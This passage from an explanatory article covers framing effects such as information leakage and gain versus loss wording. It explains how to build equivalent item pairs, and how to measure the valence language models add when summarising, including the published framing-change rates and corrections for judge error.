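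But the complete descriptions still produced a difference of about 10 points. DeKay estimated that loss wording multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. The effect was significant whichever option came first, and in three of the four scenarios. It also appeared with incomplete descriptions. In nine of the 81 comparisons, both versions state the same parts of the outcomes, and loss wording led to more gambling in all nine, significantly in seven. Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the standard effect, but the exact share is uncertain because only 118 people answered the standard versions.

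DeKay proposes that a negation is milder than a flat zero, so "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". The data fitted best when the negation counted as −0.23 instead of −1. The complete sure option, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", then averages +0.39, so it still sounds slightly good. Its counterpart, "200 people will not die and 400 people will die", averages −0.39 and sounds slightly bad. This adjustment accounted for the remaining effect. DeKay devised it after seeing earlier results and estimated the −0.23 from the new data, but the same figure also worked well in the two samples from the original experiment.

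The replication counts against the "at least" reading as the main explanation. Mandel had found that people are less likely to read "at least" into a half-described gamble than into a half-described sure option, yet in the replication the gamble's wording influenced choices almost twice as much as the sure option's.

### What a speaker's choice of wording reveals

A listener can learn different things from two descriptions even when both are complete and logically equivalent, because the speaker chose one over the other. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. Most people who hear that a glass is "half empty" will guess that it used to be full, which is reasonable if speakers tend to use the phrase for glasses that have lost water.

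The traditional view is that if two statements imply each other, whatever follows from one also follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, accept this but note that it applies to the facts themselves. A patient told that 10 of 100 people die also knows that the surgeon said so, and "the surgeon said that 10 die" is not equivalent to "the surgeon said that 90 live".

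Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the argument precise. Let C be some fact that matters to the decision, for instance that this operation is riskier than the alternatives. If surgeons are more likely to speak of deaths when C is true,

P("10 die" | C) > P("10 die" | not C),

then a patient who hears about deaths should think C more likely than one who hears about survivors:

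P(C | "10 die") > P(C | "90 live").

Suppose that half of all operations are riskier than the alternatives. Surgeons state the number of deaths for 60% of the riskier operations and 30% of the rest, and otherwise state the number of survivors. A patient who hears "10 die" should put the probability that the operation is riskier than the alternatives at 67%, and one who hears "90 live" should put it at 36%. Both patients know the same death rate, but they have good reason to feel differently about it.

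Sher and McKenzie (2006, *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*) call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that description invariance should apply only to such descriptions.

### Experiments on speakers and listeners

The argument depends on whether speakers choose their wording in this way. McKenzie and Nelson first showed that they do in 2003, using written questions about cups of water and medical treatments. Speakers were more likely to mention a property, such as how empty a cup was or how many patients died, when there was more of it than before or than usual. McKenzie and Nelson called this the reference point hypothesis.

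Sher and McKenzie then tested it with dice. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that unlikely results would come up often enough to study. When three of the six rolls were black, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three black rolls were surprisingly many for the first group and surprisingly few for the second.

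Speakers' choice of wording also reveals their opinions. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same project success rate in both cases, and then reported on it to a supervisor. They were much more likely to give the success rate for the brilliant team than for the hopeless one. Favourable wording can therefore imply a recommendation.

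Listeners pick up on these habits. Sher and McKenzie asked people to pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then set down "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full, and they had not guessed the experiment's purpose. In McKenzie and Nelson's medical scenario, people were more likely to infer that an older treatment had a lower survival rate when the new one was described as having "50% survival" rather than "50% mortality".

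McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and colleagues (2017) showing that such inferences can cause framing effects. One group read either that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or that he "missed 60% of shots", then rated his value. As usual, "made" led to higher ratings. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. People who read "made" gave lower estimates, so they believed that this player compared well with others. A third group read both the made and missed percentages, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". They had not seen a one-sided description, so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect.

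Leong and colleagues also found a much smaller effect among people who knew a lot about basketball, though these people were as susceptible as everyone else to the wording of a medical treatment. They presumably already knew how well a typical player shoots and didn't need to guess from the wording. The smaller effect is hard to explain by associations alone, because "missed" is the same unpleasant word whether or not the reader follows basketball. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the same two explanations for the ground beef result. "25% fat" may bring up bad associations, or it may imply that beef usually has less fat.

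### Objections and limits

A speaker's choice of wording depends on more than the reference point. In *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021) studied descriptions such as pass and fail rates and considered two tendencies, to mention the part that has grown and to mention the larger part. A surgeon who says that 90 of 100 patients survive may simply be naming the larger group. If so, the choice reveals little about other operations. Mentioning the 10 who die would reveal more, because they are the smaller group.

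Leakage also explains the direction of attribute framing effects better than their size. Sher and McKenzie claim only that the leaked information justifies the kind of shift researchers observe. Wording that is weak evidence about an operation can justify a slightly lower opinion of it, but not necessarily a large change in how many people accept it. To check whether leakage explains the size of the effect, a researcher would have to measure how strongly wording correlates with quality in ordinary speech.

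The evidence is even weaker for risky choices. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the disease programmes, asked which one they preferred and had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording of the sure option revealed something about the speaker's preference. But people mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whichever programme they preferred. The standard problem describes both options in terms of gains or both in terms of losses. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown why a speaker's choice of "saved" for both options should count in favour of the sure one.

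Whether the leaked information is part of what the words mean is a philosophical question. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) uses attribute framing to examine the boundary between what a sentence means and what listeners infer from its use. If "half empty" partly means "emptier than before", then "half empty" and "half full" differ in meaning as well as in what they suggest. A tester can leave this question open, since the listener learns something extra either way.

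Kahneman and Tversky defended description invariance differently. They wrote that people who discover that their answers conflict are puzzled and wish to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In 1993, Frisch found that among people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the versions deserved the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues told people about a doctor who could say either that a treatment cured 80% of patients or that 20% remained sick. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words. Hearing arguments for and against this view made no significant difference, though other arguments might have.

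McKenzie and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the wording conveyed no extra information. Some people have no settled preference between two options. They may value both a guarantee that some people survive and a chance that everyone does, without having decided which matters more. If such a person picks the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, neither choice is a mistake.

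### Three conditions for a pair of wordings

Two wordings can say the same thing in three respects. They are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are equally complete if they state the same parts of the outcome: the good part, the bad part or both. They carry the same implied information if the speaker's choice between them gives a listener no reason to draw different conclusions. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others, as the figures for the operation show.

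| Pair of wordings | Logically equivalent | Equally complete | Equal implied information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" | Yes | No | Usually not |
| "90 survive and 10 do not survive" and "90 do not die and 10 die" | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die", when the reader knows that a coin toss decided the wording | Yes | No | Yes |
| "90 survive the operation and 10 do not" and "34 are alive after five years and 66 are not" | No | Yes | No |

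Most published tests, on people or on models, use pairs like the one in the first row. If a model's advice changes between the two wordings, the cause could be the valence of the words, the half of the outcome that each version omits, or something the model inferred about the operation or the patient. A tester can narrow this down by also trying a pair like the one in the second row, where both versions mention survivors and deaths. Any change that remains is not due to the omission.

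Making the implied information equal is harder. People do not choose their words at random, and a model trained on human writing may have learned what their choices usually signal. It might treat a question worded in terms of deaths as a sign that the operation is unusually dangerous. The basketball result suggests a partial remedy. If both versions state the usual death rate for comparable operations, the model doesn't have to guess it from the wording. The model could still infer that a patient who writes about deaths is frightened and advise that patient more cautiously.

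## Writing pairs that differ only in valence

Question sensitivity, answer valence and user effect each need a different pair of texts, so a tester has to decide which one to measure before writing. The tester then lists the facts of the decision once and writes both versions from that list. A tester who instead rewords the gain version to make the loss version can easily drop a fact or make the loss sound more alarming than the facts justify.

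### Choosing what to compare

To measure question sensitivity, the tester words one question in two ways, changing the valence of either the facts or the request. Zhang and colleagues reworded the facts. One version gave a 60% chance that a treatment would lead to a positive health outcome, and the other gave "a 40% chance that it will not". In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded the request. They gave models the same clinical trial summaries and asked either how effective or how ineffective a treatment was. A model might give steady advice when the user rewords a figure, yet agree with whatever answer the user seems to expect. If a pair varies both the figure and the request, the tester can't tell which change affected the answer.

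To measure how valence affects users, the tester needs the same answer in a positive and a negative version. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, a review of research on side effects caused by expecting them, describes such a pair, in which some patients read that 60% of people will not get a sore arm from a flu vaccine and others read that 40% will. The tester should write both versions rather than collect a model's replies to two differently worded questions, because those replies may also differ in length, facts and recommendation, any of which could change what readers decide.

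To measure answer valence, the tester gives the model a source text to explain to a user. The source has to state both the good and the bad part of each outcome. If it mentions only the people who do not recover, a model that does the same may just be copying the source. One part has to come first, so the tester should reverse the order in half of the items.

### Writing the fact sheet

Before writing any prompts, Zhang and colleagues recorded each scenario as a set of fields, including the action under consideration, its benefit and downside, the outcome whose probability they would reword, and the reason the stakes were high. They then used these fields to fill in fixed templates, so only the sentence about probability differed between wordings.

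A fact sheet for advice should also give the time span and the figures for the alternative, so that readers don't have to infer them from the wording. It should list what is unknown, because writers tend to fill those gaps differently in the two versions. Here is a sheet for an invented case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a carpenter with a torn tendon in one hand should have an operation |
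| Alternative | Wearing a splint |
| Outcome counted | Full grip strength in that hand |
| Time span | 12 months from the start of treatment |
| Result of the operation | 60 of 100 people regain full grip strength and 40 do not |
| Result of the splint | 40 of 100 people regain full grip strength and 60 do not |
| Other difference | Ten weeks off work with the operation, none with the splint |
| Unknown | How much strength the other people regain |

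The recovery figures, 60 for the operation and 40 for the splint, add up to 100 so that the operation's advantage looks the same size in both versions. Under gain wording, the operation has one and a half times as many recoveries as the splint. Under loss wording, the splint has one and a half times as many people without full strength as the operation. If the recovery figures were 70 and 55 instead, the operation would have about a quarter more recoveries under gain wording (70 against 55) but a third fewer people without full strength under loss wording (30 against 45). The two versions would still be equivalent, but the operation might look more impressive under loss wording.

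### The item in both valences

The tester can now write a three-sentence answer in both valences.

| Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|
| Of 100 people who have the operation, 60 regain full grip strength within 12 months. | Of 100 people who have the operation, 40 do not regain full grip strength within 12 months. |
| Of 100 people who wear a splint instead, 40 regain it. | Of 100 people who wear a splint instead, 60 do not regain it. |
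| The operation means ten weeks off work, and the splint means none. | The operation means ten weeks off work, and the splint means none. |

The two answers differ only in their numbers and the words "do not". The tester can add the same recommendation to the end of both to find out whether valence still matters once an adviser has given an opinion. The tester can also turn the answers into questions for a model by having the carpenter attribute the figures to the surgeon, mention the time off work and ask, "Should I have the operation?"

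Each version still leaves out half of the outcome. The tester should therefore add a complete description, in which 60 people regain full grip strength and 40 do not, and a second one with the parts reversed. DeKay used both orders for every complete description in the experiment on half-described options, which turned 18 combinations into 28 conditions. An outcome with an exact opposite, such as survival, also allows complete descriptions that differ in valence. "Regain full grip strength" has no exact opposite, so only the order can vary.

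### Common faults

Small changes to the grip item can introduce a difference other than valence.

| Fault | Faulty wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only one version is complete | "60 regain full grip strength and 40 do not", paired with "40 do not regain full grip strength" | One reader gets both parts of the outcome and the other gets only the bad part |
| "Not succeeding" becomes "failing" | "The operation fails for 40 of 100 people" | Some of the 40 may have regained most of their strength |
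| Added severity | "40 are left with a weak hand for life" | The figures cover 12 months and do not show how weak the hand is |
| Unequal order or length | The loss version opens with the ten weeks off work and spends two sentences on them | The time off work gets more attention in one version |
| A recommendation in one version | "Fortunately, 60 regain full grip strength" | The writer has given an opinion of the operation |

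A negation often covers more than the opposite word does. "Failing" sounds like the natural opposite of "succeeding", so it is easy to choose, but it may leave out some cases of "not succeeding". *Affective reactions and context-dependent processing of negations* (2008) gives the example of a cereal that is "not high in fat", which could be low in fat or moderately fatty. Similarly, an operation that does not fully succeed may still help. The templates of Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because they use a negation, and a treatment that "will not lead to" a positive outcome might do harm or nothing.

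Using "do not regain" instead of "fails" probably weakens the framing effect in people only slightly. Kreiner and Gamliel (2019), in *“Alive” or “not dead”*, compared four descriptions of the same result: 65% passed, 65% didn't fail, 35% didn't pass and 35% failed. In all three of their experiments, people's responses depended a lot on whether the description counted the successes or the failures, and less on whether it used the word "pass" or "fail".

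Language models, however, may overlook the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for instance "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Their test used negated questions rather than negated facts, so these rates may not apply to advice. But if a model overlooked "not" in the grip item, it would treat 40 people as recovering with the operation and 60 with the splint. If it then recommended the splint, which would be reasonable given those numbers, the tester would mistake a reading error for a framing effect.

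As a precaution, the tester can ask the model, in separate conversations, how many people regain full strength with each treatment. The tester can also build half of the items around a bad outcome, which puts the "not" in the favourable version, as in the vaccine example (60% will not get a sore arm). In the grip item, the "not" is in the unfavourable version. If advice becomes more cautious under loss wording in both kinds of item, the word "not" is unlikely to be the cause.

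Exact opposites are hard to find, as the question templates of Yun and colleagues show. One pair asks whether a treatment is safe or dangerous, and another whether studies show that it is good or harmful. A treatment that does nothing is neither good nor harmful, so a model could consistently answer "no" to both questions. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing what each answer implied about the evidence, rather than "yes" with "no". They also had users report that a friend said the treatment "worked great" or "didn't work". These reports carry different information, so some change in the answer could be reasonable.

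### Checking that the versions are equivalent

A program can do the simplest check by subtracting each number from 100, comparing the result with the other version, and looking for any number or date that is not on the fact sheet. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic check for exact complements on all their pairs. But arithmetic will not catch a problem in the wording, such as "The operation fails for 40 of 100 people", because 60 and 40 still add up to 100.

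The tester next checks whether the gain and loss versions entail each other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is. If exactly 60 of 100 people regain full strength, then exactly 40 do not, and vice versa. But it does not follow that the operation fails for 40 people or leaves them weak for life, so a loss version that makes either claim fails the check.

Software can judge entailment, but not reliably enough to make the final decision. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that such software often treated reported claims as facts and expected events as ones that had happened. Shared words also influenced its judgments, sometimes even when a sentence was meaningless. The two versions of the grip item share almost all their words, so software with this weakness might accept them even if a number were wrong.

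An entailment check also misses "fortunately" and changes of order, because neither affects whether a sentence is true. To catch these, the tester can give each reader only one version and a blank fact sheet. Readers of both versions should enter the same figures and time span, and write "not stated" for how weak the other people's hands are and for what the writer recommends. Some people will make mistakes when they subtract from 100, so the tester should look for errors that are more common with one version.

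The tester can also use the form to ask readers how this operation compares with other hand operations. If readers of the loss version guess that the operation is worse than usual, the tester has found implied information rather than a writing error. Rewording may not remove the implication, but the tester can report it alongside the results.

Published checks more often show people both versions side by side. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether 1,072 pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing", and they agreed with an automatic check on 96.9–98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a similar check of about 1,250 pairs, with a stricter rule that kept a paraphrase only if every judge accepted it. These figures measure how often people agreed with the software, not with each other. Side-by-side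 checks also work less well for framing pairs, because someone who sees "60 regain full grip strength" next to "the operation fails for 40" may well accept the match without noticing that "fails" is the stronger word.

A language model could check the pairs at much lower cost than human readers, but it may miss most of the faulty ones. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested models on pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. On the English pairs, models asked to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority about 94–95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Most pairs were sound, however, so a checker could score well by accepting nearly all of them. The models caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose intended answer people did not support, compared with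 47% for a single person.

The models' false alarms also tended to fall on harder pairs. Among the pairs that people supported, other language models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those that the main model filter flagged. Removing everything the filter flagged raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged. These tests covered grammar, but if the same thing happened with framing pairs, a model used as a checker would discard the pairs most likely to change other models' advice, and the test would underestimate question sensitivity. A model can still flag pairs for review, as long as people decide which ones to delete.

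### Publishing the rejection rate

If a tester writes 300 pairs and publishes 200, readers can't tell whether the other 100 were removed because they were faulty or because of the results they gave. To rule out the second possibility, the tester should finish checking the pairs before any tested model answers them, and report how many pairs failed each check and how many were repaired.

Zhang and colleagues started with 288 scenarios and kept 240, selecting for realistic decisions and aiming for 60 in each field. They made this cut before generating the wordings, so the 48 dropped scenarios do not show how often pairs failed the equivalence check. Two annotators then checked that the two versions of each of the 240 scenarios had the same facts and consequences, and that neither was worded to sound more severe. The researchers revised any scenario that failed and had it reviewed again.

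In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote sets of equivalent sentences, another audited them, and the first replaced the sets that failed, up to a fixed number of attempts. The paper includes a table of rejections. After the audit, the researchers inspected ten random examples of each type and found no faults. Ten is a small sample, because even if 26% of the examples were faulty, a random ten would contain no faults about one time in 20.

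### Mirrored items

Each topic should appear in both gain and loss wording. If every medical question uses gain wording and every financial question uses loss wording, a difference in answers might come from the topic rather than the wording. A mirrored item avoids this by presenting the same topic in the opposite wording.

The student survey by Chandramouli and Gernand did not present any scenario in both gain and loss wording. Among students who had read little or no extra information before deciding, the safe option was 19 points more popular in the gain scenarios. But the gain scenarios were always about an outbreak or a reserve fund and came first, while the loss scenarios were about a storm or a wildfire and came last. The difference could therefore be due to the topics or the order as well as the wording.

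For the language models, the researchers added a mirrored version of each of the four scenarios. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read extra information first, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in seven of the eight scenarios, but in only 73% and 66% of runs in the mirrored outbreak scenario, which was described in terms of deaths. This scenario closely resembles the disease problem, so the models may have been responding to a familiar text. Chandramouli and Gernand also acknowledge that the outbreak versions may not read as exact complements, because one mentions only the people saved and the other states that 400 will die.

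### Paraphrases

A single sentence may have quirks that have nothing to do with valence. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario and measured the gap between gain and loss wording for each version. Without extra information, the gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Each version had only 60 runs per wording, so chance could explain a 7-point difference but not a 50-point one.

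The mirrored scenarios had no paraphrases, so the originals counted three times as much as the mirrors in the combined runs. This weighting made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o look less sensitive to wording than they did when every scenario had equal weight. A tester should write the same number of paraphrases for both wordings of every topic.

One way to write pairs that differ only in valence is to paraphrase everything except the sentence about probability. Zhang and colleagues left a blank for that sentence in each paraphrase and filled it with the gain or loss version. Their reviewers required each paraphrase to keep the original's people, amounts, deadlines and preferences, and to add no emotion, recommendation or reason.

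Paraphrasing a question in simpler language can also remove information. Yun and colleagues used a model to put medical terms into plain language, had a physician and a health communication expert on their team review the results, and removed five trial reviews whose terms they could not simplify accurately or at all. One question they kept was "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" Its plain version, "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?", no longer names the treatments or the type of cancer. This matters less when both wordings of a pair use the same plain terms, but comparing plain questions with technical ones would also mean comparing different facts.

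### Unfamiliar scenarios

*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises researchers for giving models published psychology problems without changing the wording or the order of the tasks, because the models may simply reproduce text from their training data. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that GPT-3 gave humanlike answers to all 12 familiar problems they tried, but that small changes often produced very different answers. One problem states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When the researchers asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, even though those percentages leave no black cabs.

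A program can easily create new items from a fact sheet by changing the occupation, the injury, the treatments and the numbers while keeping the structure. But a model can still recognise the type of experiment when the content is new. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B the textbook framing problem and an invented problem with the same structure. When the prompt presented them as routine tasks, the gap between gain and loss wording was about 2 points for both. When the prompt named the effect being tested, the gap was 62 points for the textbook problem and 79 for the invented one.

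The larger gap on the invented problem means the model was not just reproducing the published percentages. It may have learned what framing experiments usually find and answered accordingly. Bose used only one problem of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 could be due to those particular problems. It is still safest to leave out anything that makes a question look like an experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand began their prompts with "You are a participant in a decision-making study", which a carpenter asking about a torn tendon would not write.

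Bose's 2-point gaps do not prove that the model is insensitive to wording either. It chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, so a moderate effect might not have been enough to change its choice. If a model always recommends the operation in the grip item, the tester can increase the time off work in both versions until the advice is mixed. The tester should adjust it by the overall share of recommendations, without looking at the gap between the wordings, to avoid keeping items that happened to show a large effect.

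A drawback of invented facts is that they may make the model more sensitive to wording. In another of Bose's experiments, a misleading number in the prompt did not affect the same model's answer when it could already answer correctly, but when the question was about an invented quantity, its answer was close to that number. With an invented treatment, the model similarly has only the user's description to go on, unlike with a well-known operation. A tester who wants to apply the results to ordinary medical questions should include a separate group of items about real treatments, with real figures.

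## Measuring the valence a model adds to its answer

When a model explains or summarises a source text, a tester can score the source and the answer for how favourable they sound. Any difference between the scores is valence that the model has added or removed. Researchers have used word lists, trained classifiers, other language models and people to do the scoring, and these methods can give different scores for the same answer.

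### Scoring one answer four ways

Suppose the carpenter with the torn tendon has a leaflet that states both sides of each result, and asks a model to explain it.

| Leaflet | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Of 100 people who have the operation, 60 regain full grip strength within 12 months and 40 do not. Of 100 people who wear a splint, 40 regain it and 60 do not. The operation means ten weeks off work, and the splint means none. | Fortunately, 60 of 100 people who have the operation regain full grip strength within 12 months. Of those who wear a splint, 60 of 100 do not. |

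The answer's figures are all correct, but the answer gives only the good side of the operation's result and only the bad side of the splint's. It also adds "fortunately" and leaves out the ten weeks off work. Four instruments might score the two texts as follows. The human ratings are invented, and the rubric scores are those a judge would give if it made no mistakes.

| Instrument | Leaflet | Answer |
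|---|---|---|
| Word list (good words minus bad words) | +3 | +3 |
| Sides stated (operation, splint) | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Model judge with a rubric | Both sides of each result, nothing missing, no opinion | One side of each result, time off work missing, one opinion |
| Five human raters (how good the operation sounds, −3 to +3) | +0.6 | +1.6 |

A word list is the simplest kind of sentiment classifier, a program that scores the emotional tone of a text. This one counts "fortunately", "regain" and "strength" as good words. The answer contains each of them once, and the leaflet contains "regain" twice and "strength" once, so both score 3 and the measured change is zero. Dividing by length would make the answer look more positive than the leaflet (11 good words per 100 compared with 7), but only because the answer is shorter.

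Subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones can also hide a change. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a word-list comparison of essays before and after language models revised them. The revisions increased positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%. Because both increased, a tester who looked only at the difference could miss much of the change.

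Classifiers trained on labelled examples can take context into account, so they may correctly classify "do not regain" as negative. But they usually give the whole text one label, which can't show that this answer makes one treatment sound good and the other bad.

Counting sides avoids this problem. On DeKay and Dou's scale for half-described options, the operation scores +1 because the answer states only its good side, and the splint scores −1 because the answer states only its bad side. Both score 0 in the leaflet. Subtracting the splint's score from the operation's gives a pull of 2 towards the operation, the largest possible. Averaging the two scores would give 0 and hide that pull. The count misses "fortunately" and the time off work because neither is a side of a recovery figure.

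A model judge can look for all of these if the tester gives it a rubric, a list of specific questions. The questions here are which side of each result the text states, which facts from the leaflet are missing, and which words express an opinion that the leaflet does not. But the rubric's wording can bias the judge. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* by giving judge models evaluation questions in both positive and negated forms. A tester can do the same by asking whether an answer sounds favourable and, in a separate conversation, whether it sounds unfavourable.

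Human ratings come closest to measuring how the text sounds to a reader, which is what matters. The raters in the example thought that even the leaflet slightly favoured the operation, as its facts do, so the tester has to compare the answer's +1.6 with the leaflet's rating. The ratings don't show whether the difference came from "fortunately", the missing half of each result or the missing weeks off work.

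People and models can also disagree about mixed texts. *WildFrame* (2025) tested models on 1,000 statements that combine something good with something bad, such as winning a top prize but losing all one's friends. The models' sentiment labels correlated with people's, but for some models the correlation was only a little above 0.5, where 1 would be perfect.

### Separating wording from omission

Shortening "60 regain it and 40 do not" to "60 regain it" removes no information, because the reader can subtract 60 from 100. Leaving out the ten weeks off work removes a fact that the reader can't infer. Adding "fortunately" introduces an opinion. Only the first change is equivalence framing, but all three changes can affect a sentiment score.

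To separate these effects, the tester can first add the missing facts to the answer in the leaflet's own words and score it again. Any difference that disappears was due to the omission. The tester can then delete opinion words such as "fortunately" and rescore the text. Any difference that remains comes from stating only one side of each result.

Published examples of changed tone are often omissions. In ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, a summary calls a headlamp bright and versatile but drops the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port, which a reader could not infer from the summary.

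Checking a summary for accuracy does not detect valence added through selection or wording. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, split each news summary into sentences and had a model check each one against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be verified from it. But a summary that left out every piece of good news could still score 100% on this check, so selection and wording need their own measurements. Media Bias Detector's *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* similarly notes that journalists can mislead with true statements through either selection or wording.

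### How often summaries change the label

The best-known measurement of answer valence is the study of summaries by Alessa and colleagues, in which a model labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The sources were 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and the labels came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that was not among those tested. The score is the framing-change fraction:

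φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of texts, and I equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. If 160 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their source, φ is 16%. The formula counts any change of tone as a fault, which is open to dispute, and gives a shift from negative to positive the same weight as one from neutral to positive.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, four models changed the label in an average of 21.86% of cases. On the reviews, the rate was 14.5–16.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and two small Llama models from Meta, and 34.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. On the interviews, all four rates were between 21.9% and 26.2%.

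The average rose to 26.42% in the published version, entirely because Alessa and colleagues added two models after a peer reviewer asked about them. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B changed the label of 27.8% of reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and Google's Gemma-3-27B changed 26.5% and 41.9%. Averaging these four figures with the original eight gives the published average. Both models were newer than the original four, so the results do not suggest that the problem was disappearing as models improved.

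The first version also reports the direction of each change. Adding up the changes in each direction gives the following shares of all summaries.

| Model | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
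| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

When summarizing reviews, three of the models made them more positive about as often as more negative, while Phi-3-mini mostly made them less positive. The most common change for every model was from a positive review to a neutral summary, at 6.2–7.4% of summaries for the first three models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. Only 1.6–2.6% of summaries changed a neutral review to a positive one. Interview summaries were slightly more positive overall than the interviews, mainly because the models summarized some negative interviews as neutral.

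This does not fit the press reports of a positive slant. UC San Diego, for instance, describes the bias in the summaries as "a positive framing". The summaries in the researchers' experiment on buying decisions did have a positive framing, because the researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the first version, only about 4% of each model's review summaries had changed in that way. The table gives directions only for the original four models, so it doesn't show which way Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B shifted the tone.

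The paper's first version describes the reviews as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had selected the 1,000 longest within a length limit. Long reviews are more likely to mix praise with complaints, and one peer reviewer objected that the method forces mixed reviews into a single category.

In one example from the paper, a customer likes a tablet's price, speed, weight and apps, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, labelled the review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary left out the praise for the price, speed and weight, but the review was arguably already negative, since the customer was disappointed and returning the tablet. If so, the summary kept the tone and the judge mislabelled the review.

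### How judge error creates apparent changes

Even if no summary changed the tone of its source, an imperfect judge would sometimes give the two texts different labels. Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews and found that it was right 92% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate on summaries, that its errors on the two texts are independent, and that they split evenly between the two wrong labels. The labels then match in two situations:

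- Both are right: 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6%
- Both are wrong in the same way: 2 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.3%

In the remaining 15% of pairs, the labels differ although the tone has not changed. This 15% rate is about the same as the change rates of GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models on reviews.

The true share of false changes was probably lower. A review and a faithful summary of it contain much of the same material, so whatever causes the judge to make an error on one is likely to cause a similar error on the other. The errors are therefore not independent and often cancel out.

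The 92% is also an imperfect measure of the judge's accuracy, because the accuracy test used a different task from the main study. In the test, GPT-4o-mini predicted how many stars a customer had given, with one or two stars counted as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. In the main study, it classified the framing of a text. Customers sometimes give four stars to a product they mostly complain about, so some answers scored as errors may have been correct readings of the text. The test also included no interviews or summaries.

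A tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for it. Let c be the true share of summaries that change the tone, f the share of unchanged pairs that the judge labels differently, and m the share of real changes that it misses. The observed change rate is

observed = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f,

so

c = (observed − f) / (1 − m − f).

If f and m are both 10%, an observed rate of 26.42% corresponds to a true rate of 20.5%. If f is 20% and m is still 10%, the true rate is only 9.2%. To estimate f and m, the tester can have people label a random sample of sources and summaries, with each rater seeing only one text from a pair.

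However, judge error cannot easily explain why shifts in one direction are more common than shifts in the other. When a summary has the same valence as its source, a judge that is equally error-prone on both texts is as likely to mislabel one as the other, so its errors produce as many apparent shifts from positive to neutral as from neutral to positive. On the reviews, shifts from positive to neutral were at least two and a half times as common as the reverse, which suggests that the models did tone down praise.

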